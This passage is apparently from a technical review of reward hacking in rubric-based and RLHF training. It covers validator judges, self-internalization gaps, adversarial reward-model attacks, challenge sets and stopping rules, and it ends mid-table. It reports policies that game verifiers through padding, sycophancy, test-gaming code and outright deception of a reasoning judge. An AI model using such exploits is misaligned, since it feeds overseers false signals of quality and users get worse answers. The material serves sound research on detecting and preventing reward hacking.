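Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such a judge's score as gold reward plus bias plus noise. The biases include favouring long or flattering answers, which different judges could easily share.

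*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, with criteria such as listing at least three symptoms of a disease. A language model, the verifier, decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the rubric's total weight. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

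A panel of three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. On the untrained policy's responses, the verifier GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The other verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. The panel wasn't fully independent of the verifiers, because OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both verifiers.

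Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They define the exploitation rate as

$$\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

This measures what the policy learned in the latest stretch of training. The overclaim fraction in *Rubric Dropout* is similar, but it includes every criterion that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects, whether the policy gained that credit recently or earlier.

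With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when trained on medical questions with the weak verifier.

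The rise may not be entirely due to exploitation. A policy that has stopped learning still gains and loses credits by chance from one checkpoint to the next, and the verifier's mistakes are probably more common among those borderline cases. When real improvement slows, these cases make up more of the new credits, so the rate rises.

The panel's reward is easier to interpret. In the weak medical run, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept climbing. HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar peak. The policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter, but the scores they list give 19%.) The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step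 450.

As a validator, the panel would have stopped the weak runs at about the right time. We can't credit this to its different model families alone, because its members were also much better graders than GPT-4o-mini. A judge from another family that was as weak as GPT-4o-mini might have done far worse. GPT-4o-mini mistakenly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, treated implied content as stated, and gave credit for loosely related content.

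The judges on the panel may share mistakes too. Each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but against human experts' grades they scored only 79 to 81 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to accuracy on passes and on fails. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so by this measure it was as good as the panel. The panel's near-unanimity is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, although agreement rates and macro-F1 aren't directly comparable, the two measurements used different responses, and experts also disagree with one another.

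### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Having three leading models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. They then calculate how probable the policy would find those same responses with the rubric and without it. The gap is

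$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token. If tokens typically have a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is $\log(0.4/0.5)$, or about −0.22. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. The time to stop is when the gap is closest to zero, before it levels off or widens again.

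The method relies on the policy responding well when it can see the rubric. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Scores with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak medical run, so the policy had a steady target to approach. Learning to exploit the verifier's mistakes presumably doesn't bring the policy closer to that target.

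In all four main runs, the gap and the panel's reward had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap peaked in the middle of training with the weak verifier and near the end with the strong one. The verifier's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run.

Mahmoud and colleagues also report the stopping loss for the three policy sizes trained with the weak medical verifier, using the panel's reward as the gold standard. Choosing the stopping point by the gap lost at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the verifier's reward. These losses are small because the panel's reward fell little after its peak. Each setup had only one training run, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

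This signal can't always replace a validator. It requires a rubric for each prompt, which ordinary preference comparisons don't include. It also measures how well the policy has learned the rubric's criteria, so it can't show whether those criteria are wrong.

### When the validator shares the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found that problem in the runs that had looked healthiest. Their panel of three models preferred the final policy from the strong medical run to its starting policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when judging without it.

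The judges without a rubric also rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Starting policy | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Overall quality | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, responses went from meeting 28% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 43%, but met slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones.

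This evidence is correlational, but results on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22% of the weight, give it some support. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, overall quality without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points, instead of about one.

The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of their preference for the starting policy must come from these instructions. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on the criteria, but it doesn't settle which policy users would prefer, because no people compared the two.

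For a validator, the rubric matters more than the choice of model. A judge from any company would have kept a late checkpoint from the strong run if it applied the rubric well. The rubric's omissions are part of the shared error $S$ for every judge that uses it. Labelling guidelines can cause the same problem with ordinary preference data.

A stronger verifier helped. On medical questions, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. But in all four runs, the judges without a rubric still preferred the starting policy to the final one. An intermediate checkpoint might have beaten both, and a validator with its own criteria, especially for errors and padding, would have had some chance of finding it.

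### Judges that reason before they score

Having the judge reason before it scores could also make it harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. The gold judge scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

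With judges that scored immediately, every policy overoptimised. The training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores peaked and then fell steeply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. In these runs, a validator that resembled the gold judge would have been very useful for deciding when to stop training.

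By contrast, when policies were trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. A test on fixed responses wouldn't have predicted this, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement, while the largest judge that scored without reasoning first got 87.8.

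The high gold scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of the best-scoring policies and found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing what the user asked. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions several times didn't prevent this. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. In the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, although this test used different prompts and compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them individually. Using a separate model as the validator therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, so this result doesn't show that the policy would fool judges from every family.

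Further tests suggest why the deception carried over to the gold judge. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the policies overoptimised in the usual way and their gold scores fell. Giving the largest immediate-scoring judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but gold scores still collapsed. Agreement rose with the length of a judge's reasoning, from 80 at about 43 tokens to 89 at about 980, and policies trained against the more thorough judges got higher gold scores.

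Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning works better than supervising only its verdicts. But a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, so that both overrate the same responses. The experiment can't distinguish a better judge from one that shares the gold judge's weaknesses, because it measures success by the gold judge's scores. Either way, a validator based on the gold judge would have kept the latest checkpoints, which were probably among the least useful to people. A developer who uses the same language model to label comparisons and choose checkpoints takes the same risk. Reading a sample of responses from the chosen checkpoint is an easy precaution.

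### What each kind of separation buys

The theoretical case for training the validator on separate comparisons remains good, but there is surprisingly little evidence that this is a safeguard by itself. Bai and colleagues saw a gap open between reward models trained on different halves of the comparisons, but they didn't train a second reward model on the same half, so their result doesn't show how much of the gap came from the random seed alone. Gleave and Irving gained little from giving ensemble members different data.

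Training a validator with a new fine-tuning seed requires no extra comparisons. In the summarisation test by Eisenstein and colleagues, such a validator detected error worth 11% of the proxy gain, and one with a new pretraining seed detected 24%. Few developers can afford to pretrain a second model, but they can build a validator on an open model from another family. That model probably differs from the proxy at least as much as two seeds of one model differ from each other, although Eisenstein and colleagues did not compare the two options directly. Wang and colleagues found that policies don't exploit proxies from their own family detectably more, but this finding concerns the policy and the proxy, not the proxy and the validator. Any benefit of using a different family can also disappear if one model is trained on the other's judgements.

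Changing the criteria had the largest effect. In the strong medical run, 432 prompts produced a clear majority verdict both with and without the rubric. On 304 of them, the same three judges chose the final policy with the rubric and the starting policy without it. New instructions take very little effort to write, but they change the definition of quality, and no model can determine which definition is right. If two validators with different criteria choose different checkpoints, a developer should use human judgements to decide between them.

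## Shifted data, perturbations and challenge sets in the validation reward

Changing a validator's instructions changes its definition of quality, so a developer who is satisfied with that definition can change the validator's data instead. A validator trained on a second sample of ordinary comparisons would share many of the training reward model's errors, which is why the LessWrong proposal suggested deliberately making the sample different. The developer could take comparisons from another source, rewrite responses without changing their meaning, search for responses that fool a reward model, or collect cases that reward models tend to get wrong. Researchers have built all four kinds of data, but almost always to test or improve training reward models rather than to choose a checkpoint. Claims about how each kind would move the stopping point are therefore mostly inference.

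### Training on hard cases and testing on them

Suppose a developer has 2,000 comparisons, each between a fluent answer with a factual error and a plainer, correct one. If one candidate validator ranks 85% of them correctly and another 70%, the developer has a reason to prefer the first. But the developer can't use this test, or any other test on fixed comparisons, to pick a checkpoint.

The developer can instead add these comparisons to the validator's training data, so that the validator learns to score fluent errors lower. If the policy becomes more fluent and less accurate, the validation curve then starts to fall sooner. Comparisons used for training can no longer be used to test the validator, so the developer would have to hold some out.

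You can also use the prompts alone and have every checkpoint answer these difficult questions. This changes which behaviour the validation average measures, but it doesn't make the validator score that behaviour more accurately. If the validator gives fluent errors high scores, it will do so on difficult prompts too.

### Comparisons from another source

A developer can shift the validation data by changing the prompts, the labellers, or the models that write the responses. New labellers may not share the first group's taste for repetition at the end of a response. New prompts may separate two features that went together in the original data, such as length and completeness. Either change can make the stopping point earlier or later. If the new labellers dislike something the policy is learning, the validation score will peak earlier, and if they value an improvement that the first group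 overlooked, it will peak later.

A reward model can also perform worse on unfamiliar data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that PPO results dropped significantly when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the policy. Their reward model was used to train the policy, but a validator trained only on mathematics questions will probably judge ordinary chat badly too.

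The most important shift is towards the policy's own later outputs, because a validator's mistakes affect the choice of checkpoint only if some checkpoint writes text that the validator misjudges. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to watch for this drift by tracking when verifiers disagree and when responses get unusually high rewards that independent checks don't support. Bai and colleagues got a better policy when the reward model's data included responses from newer policies.

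To build such data, a developer could run the RL training once as a pilot, take an early and a late response to the same prompt, and have people choose between them. Their choices show whether people prefer the later policy's responses, which is almost what the stopping rule has to determine. If people prefer the late responses, the validator learns to score them higher and training stops later; otherwise, it stops earlier. However, the comparisons contain only the exploits that appeared in the pilot run, and a new run against a retrained reward model may produce others.

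A reward can stay reliable despite drift. In an experiment in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's reward was its estimated probability that an answer was correct. An answer key hidden from the judge showed whether each of the 25,600 responses that the policy wrote during each run was correct. The judge's expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between its stated probability and the actual success rate, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat throughout training. However, the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters. Most preference data also has no answer key, so people would have to label samples from several checkpoints to repeat this check.

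### Rewriting responses without changing their meaning

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the comparisons in RewardBench, an older test set for reward models, in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some changes are mechanical, such as wrapping the prompt and response in quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or text converted to speech and back. The rest are specific to a subject. In the mathematics comparisons, for example, every correct solution originally put its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

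All ten reward models tested, of different types and sizes, lost accuracy. Among the seven that score responses directly, the most accurate on the original comparisons lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks a validator by its score on one polished test set may therefore pick the wrong model.

Rewrites can expose errors that depend on surface form, such as the error about boxed answers, which two reward models trained on halves of the mathematics data would share. If the policy raises its score by boxing everything, the score from a validator that ignores boxes will stop rising with it, and training will stop earlier. Rewrites can't expose errors about content, such as rewarding flattery, because a paraphrase preserves the content. Sensitivity to wording does no harm if it affects every checkpoint equally.

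To make reward models less sensitive, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response and added a penalty on the difference between the two scores:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the score that people gave, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On chat comparisons, the usual training gave 93.6% accuracy, falling to 78.3% after the 28 changes. With the penalty, accuracy started lower, at 90.5%, but fell only to 82.6%. The model had trained only on paraphrases, yet it also coped better with the other changes. The penalty didn't help everywhere. On safety comparisons, it lowered accuracy on both the original and the altered versions.

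Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, or to choose training examples for a policy. A language-model judge preferred the results from the more robust model in up to 59% of cases.

A developer could also paraphrase the policy's responses before an ordinary validator scores them. This is riskier, because the paraphraser may repair real damage. If a late checkpoint writes without punctuation, the paraphraser will probably restore the punctuation, and training will stop too late. Penalising differences during the validator's training avoids this, since the validator still scores what the policy wrote.

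### Searching for responses that fool a reward model

Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a language model to find a reward model's mistakes. The attacking model earns

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y),$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the score from a second reward model, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. It earns this only if $R_1$ exceeds the average for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. In other words, the attack takes the gap between a training and a validation reward model and maximises it.

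The synthetic test used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and two smaller reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. For every test prompt, the attack found a response that its target model scored above average but the gold model scored more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Those models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

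In the experiment, disagreement between the two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with gold reward on the attacking model's responses, but only −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy. Gleave and Irving's weak results also came from ordinary responses. A small gap between the training and validation scores may therefore mean very little, but a very large one is a warning.

Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with a good response from the starting policy and label the attack as worse, without human annotation. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the reward model's training data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They report that RLHF against the retrained reward model could run for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

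Adding the same 1,000 pairs to the training reward model's data would delay the stop, while adding them to the validator's data would make it earlier. Training the reward model on them removes exploits, so gold reward can keep rising for longer. Training the validator on them lowers its scores for policies that use such exploits, so the validation reward peaks earlier. Using the pairs for both would make the two models more alike, which a separate validator is meant to avoid.

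These pairs may not make a good validator by themselves, for two reasons. The preferred response always comes from the starting policy and the rejected one is always unusual, so the validator could learn to penalize anything unfamiliar. It would behave like a KL penalty and stop the run early even when the policy was improving. The attacks are also far worse than the responses ordinary overtraining produces. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the best number of steps, only 1.3% of its responses on test prompts met the strict definition of a successful attack.

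The search also misses responses that both reward models overrate, because it rewards responses that the second model dislikes. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* for the method's weaker results in their tests. Their alternative also trains an attacking policy, the Hacker, but replaces the second reward model with a small classifier, the Auditor. The Auditor estimates whether a response is genuine or an exploit from the internal state that the reward model uses to compute its score, without access to the score itself.

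The Auditor's genuine examples are preferred responses from the original comparisons. Its exploits are Hacker responses that outscore the preferred response but differ from the rejected response in an unusual way, measured by the direction of the difference in the reward model's internal state. The two models train in alternation, with the Hacker also rewarded for escaping detection. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and use it to shrink the reward of suspicious responses in a normal RL run. These are their results with Llama 3.1 8B:

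| Policy | Sycophancy rate | Average response length | Code that games the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained by the method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 tokens | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

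The Hacker's responses were somewhat better retraining data than those found through disagreement, but most of the improvement over both came from the Auditor.

An Auditor could provide a stopping signal by measuring what share of each checkpoint's responses look like exploits. Beigi and colleagues found that this share grew during training, reaching 26% in the sycophancy setting, 40% for length and 42% for code. They didn't test whether stopping when the share reached a certain level would find the best checkpoint. Among responses with high rewards, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average score of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, while the reward model scored the two groups almost equally. The genuine responses came from the same pool as the Auditor's training examples, so these scores may overstate how well the Auditor distinguishes them from exploits. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that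 the method may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data. For example, flattery looks like an ordinary preferred response if labellers reward it.

The three faults appeared at different times. With code, true performance diverged from the proxy reward early and abruptly, and fell below its starting level. With length, it peaked early and then declined while the proxy reward kept rising. Sycophancy took much longer to separate from the proxy. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length detected the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. AUC is the chance of ranking a genuine response above an exploit, and 0.5 is guessing. Detection was weaker between code and either of the other faults, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62. A validator built around one known fault will therefore stop training when that fault appears, which may be too early or too late for the others.

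### Whether hard tests predict results after optimisation

A challenge set often gets its labels from something other than ordinary preference, so it can expose errors that labellers and reward models share. Malik and colleagues built a test set of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checks whether the response obeyed. In another category, two language models had to agree that a response was accurate. The best reward model scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Training a validator on data like this would usually move the stop earlier, because people choose such cases for being overrated, but only if the policy got worse at them.

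Such data is useful for choosing a validator only if success on it predicts something about optimised policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this against human judgement. They measured reward models on 16,038 human preferences and on 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program could check for correctness. Their 12 metrics included accuracy on pairs, agreement with people about the ranking of 20 language models, and the quality of the response chosen from 32. They then used nine of the reward models to select training pairs, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

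The nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the Arena's scale, and the untrained model scored 1178. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, scored lowest. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how well its policy did. The correlation was stronger, at 0.80, when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area. Scores on RewardBench, which already included adversarial cases, correlated negatively with the Arena votes.

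With only nine reward models, a standard calculation puts the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 at roughly 0.3 to 0.96. The 0.80 also came from the best of several ways of combining categories. Frick and colleagues point out that DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so it gives a policy less chance to exploit the reward model than PPO does.

Their data offer some encouraging evidence for using reward models as validators, which they don't discuss. Athene-RM-70B, one of the reward models, matched human preferences on only 66.6% of individual pairs, but its ranking of the 20 language models correlated at 0.93 with the human ranking. A validator does something similar when it ranks checkpoints by their average score. However, checkpoints from one run differ much less than 20 separate models do, and none of those 20 had been trained against Athene-RM-70B.

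Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of test predict overoptimisation itself. They used mathematics, where correctness can serve as the gold reward. For each of 14 reward models, they picked the best of up to 1,024 responses and fitted one curve $f$ to the gold reward and another curve $g$ to the proxy reward, using the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves, relative to the area under the gold curve:

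$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the end of the range. They then compared $\gamma$ with scores from 16 test designs. A selection shows how much the design matters ($r^2$ is the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that the test score accounts for):

| Correct solutions in each test item | Incorrect solutions in each test item | $r^2$ |
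|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| One written by a person, reworked by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| One written by a person, reworked by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One written by a person, reworked by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| One written by a person, reworked by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
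| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass the first test using differences unrelated to correctness, such as length. Including a variety of incorrect solutions helped far more than restyling a single one. But Wu and colleagues got better reward models by training on rewrites, so rewrites may be more useful for training reward models than for testing them.

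These tests used the same mathematics problems as the measurement of $\gamma$, which probably raised the correlations, although the first design didn't benefit from the overlap. Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test purely for its match with $\gamma$. One design with an $r^2$ near 0.9 against $\gamma$ had only 0.74 against PPO results, while another had more than 0.83. A stopping rule also has to locate the peak of a curve, which $\gamma$ doesn't do because it summarises the whole curve.

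The relationship between benchmark scores and best-of-n results can also vary by subject. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of subtle errors and misleading style, reports that reward models with higher scores produced larger best-of-n gains in mathematics and code. When Kim and colleagues tried the benchmark on safety, reward models with higher scores produced worse best-of-n results, though they relied on a language model to judge safety.

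Malik and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the score on their test set had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks when the reward model chose from 16 responses. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, and those with test scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. But when the reward model and the policy started from different models, the policy often failed to improve, even if the reward model had a top score.

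That result concerns the reward model that drives the updates, so it doesn't necessarily count against building a validator on another model family. A validator only ranks finished responses, as in best-of-n sampling, where test scores remained a good guide. The comparison is imperfect because best-of-n responses come from an unchanged policy, while a validator scores responses from a policy that has drifted.

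Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate PPO checkpoint for each reward model, so their results don't distinguish a policy that peaked and then collapsed from one that levelled off, which is the distinction most relevant to stopping. *R-Align* (2026) describes such a collapse. Two language-model judges with comparable scores on three hard benchmarks, including the one from Malik and colleagues, each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one of the policies collapsed on general knowledge, science, code and instruction following. Because the benchmark scores did not predict this, a developer should test a candidate validator on outputs from an overtrained policy as well as on hard benchmarks.

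### The price of stopping early or late

Overrepresenting hard cases in a validator makes it pessimistic. On the reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues, stopping too early loses less reward than overshooting by the same factor, but a pessimistic validator can still do more harm than good. In the following invented run, the validator judges every response correctly, but hard prompts make up half of its prompts and only a tenth of real use.

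| Training step | Quality on ordinary prompts | Quality on hard prompts | Gold reward | Validation score | Gold reward if hard prompts matter five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| 400 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| 500 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.32 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 600 | 1.5 | −2.2 | 1.13 | −0.35 | 0.25 |

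The validation score peaks at step 200 and gold reward at step 500. Measured by the ordinary average, stopping at the validation peak forgoes 0.37, or 28% of the possible gain. A validator that shared the training reward model's errors and selected the last checkpoint would lose only 0.19.

The last column reverses this. If a failure on a hard prompt does five times as much damage, for example because those prompts concern medicine or self-harm, the best checkpoint is at step 300. The pessimistic choice then loses 0.07, compared with 0.97 for the last checkpoint. The two choices are equally good when a point of quality on hard prompts matters about 1.7 times as much as a point on ordinary ones.

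The case for pessimism is therefore strongest where failures are serious and hard to undo. Frick and colleagues found that weak categories predict results better than averages, and Beigi and colleagues saw an abrupt collapse in their code experiments. Both results give pessimism some empirical support.

One objection to using a challenge set is that it may consist of cases that users rarely meet and the policy rarely produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives a theoretical version of this objection. If the proxy and gold rewards differ only on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces, training on either one leads to nearly the same policy. Errors on responses that the proxy already scores below the starting average also usually do little damage, because training doesn't favour those responses. A validator that performs badly on such cases may still be adequate for choosing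 a checkpoint.

This protection is limited because the proof covers a simplified kind of policy, and the probability below which an output counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the guarantee becomes empty in a long run. In the same work, accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

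A developer can most easily control the weight given to hard cases. The number of hard cases in a validation set usually reflects how many somebody happened to collect, but it should reflect how often users meet them and how much a failure matters. In the invented run, giving hard prompts a fifth of the weight instead of half moves the validation peak to step 400. That choice loses 0.01 if all prompts matter equally and 0.07 if hard prompts matter five times as much, so a moderate weight does well even when the developer is unsure how much hard prompts matter.

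## Stopping rules and their alternatives

A validator gives the developer only one noisy score per checkpoint, whatever data it was trained on. Different rules for interpreting those scores can lead to very different choices of checkpoint from the same run.

### Four rules on one run

Four simple rules are:

1. Highest score: train to the planned end and keep the checkpoint with the highest validation score.
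2. Lasting fall: stop when the validation score has fallen a set number of evaluations in a row, and keep the highest-scoring checkpoint so far.
3. Gap limit: stop when the training score exceeds the validation score by more than a set amount, and keep the previous checkpoint.
4. KL budget: stop when the policy's KL divergence passes a set limit, and keep the last checkpoint within it.

In the following invented run, the validator shares some of the training reward model's error, so its score stays high after gold reward peaks at step 500. The validator's score also varies randomly by about 0.1 in either direction.

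| Step | KL (nats) | Training score | Validation score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 15 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 24 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 35 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 600 | 48 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 700 | 63 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 800 | 80 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 99 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

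The rules give these results:

| Rule | Setting | Training ends at step | Checkpoint kept | Stopping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | – | 1,000 | 900 | 0.8 |
| Lasting fall | 1 fall | 400 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Lasting fall | 2 falls | 800 | 600 | 0.1 |
| Lasting fall | 3 falls | 1,000 | 900 | 0.8 |
| Gap limit | 0.5 | 400 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Gap limit | 1.0 | 700 | 600 | 0.1 |
| Gap limit | 2.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
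| KL budget | 30 nats | 500 | 400 | 0.1 |
| KL budget | 100 nats | 1,000 | 900 | 0.8 |
| No rule | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

Keeping the checkpoint with the highest score works badly here because the score at step 900 is high by chance. A developer can guard against this by keeping the earliest checkpoint that scores within some margin of the highest. With a margin of 0.15, the developer would keep the checkpoint from step 600 and lose only 0.1.

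The other rules depend heavily on their settings, and a developer has no gold reward scores to choose them by. Under the lasting-fall rule, noise can look like a decline. If the true curve is flat and the errors are independent, three successive scores will fall in order one time in six. In a series of ten such scores, the chance of two falls in a row somewhere is 77%, and the chance of three in a row is 23%. A false alarm on a plateau loses little gold reward, but slow improvement can look much like a plateau. Scoring more prompts at each checkpoint makes the two easier to tell apart.

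Stopping when the gap between the training and held-out reward models' scores reaches a set limit can end a run while quality is still rising, and the right limit depends on how widely each model's scores vary. A KL budget doesn't need a held-out reward model, but the developer must choose its value before the run, as with a KL penalty.

### Stopping after two falls

*EvalStop* applies the lasting-fall rule to a computing platform that many customers share. When an RLHF job's score on downstream tests falls twice in a row, the software ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and frees its GPUs for other work.

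Its developers tested the rule in a simulation of 200 jobs on 64 GPUs, repeated with five random seeds. The simulation used no language models and generated each job's scores from a formula. About 80% of the jobs were RLHF, and the rest were other kinds of fine-tuning. In roughly 60% of the RLHF jobs, the test score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped, to imitate reward hacking. In the remaining RLHF jobs, it rose steadily to the end with some noise. The software received a score each time a job completed another 15% of its planned length, but it wasn't given the job's type.

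The developers compared the rule with two simpler ones. Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were hacking, and recall is the share of hacking jobs that the rule stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
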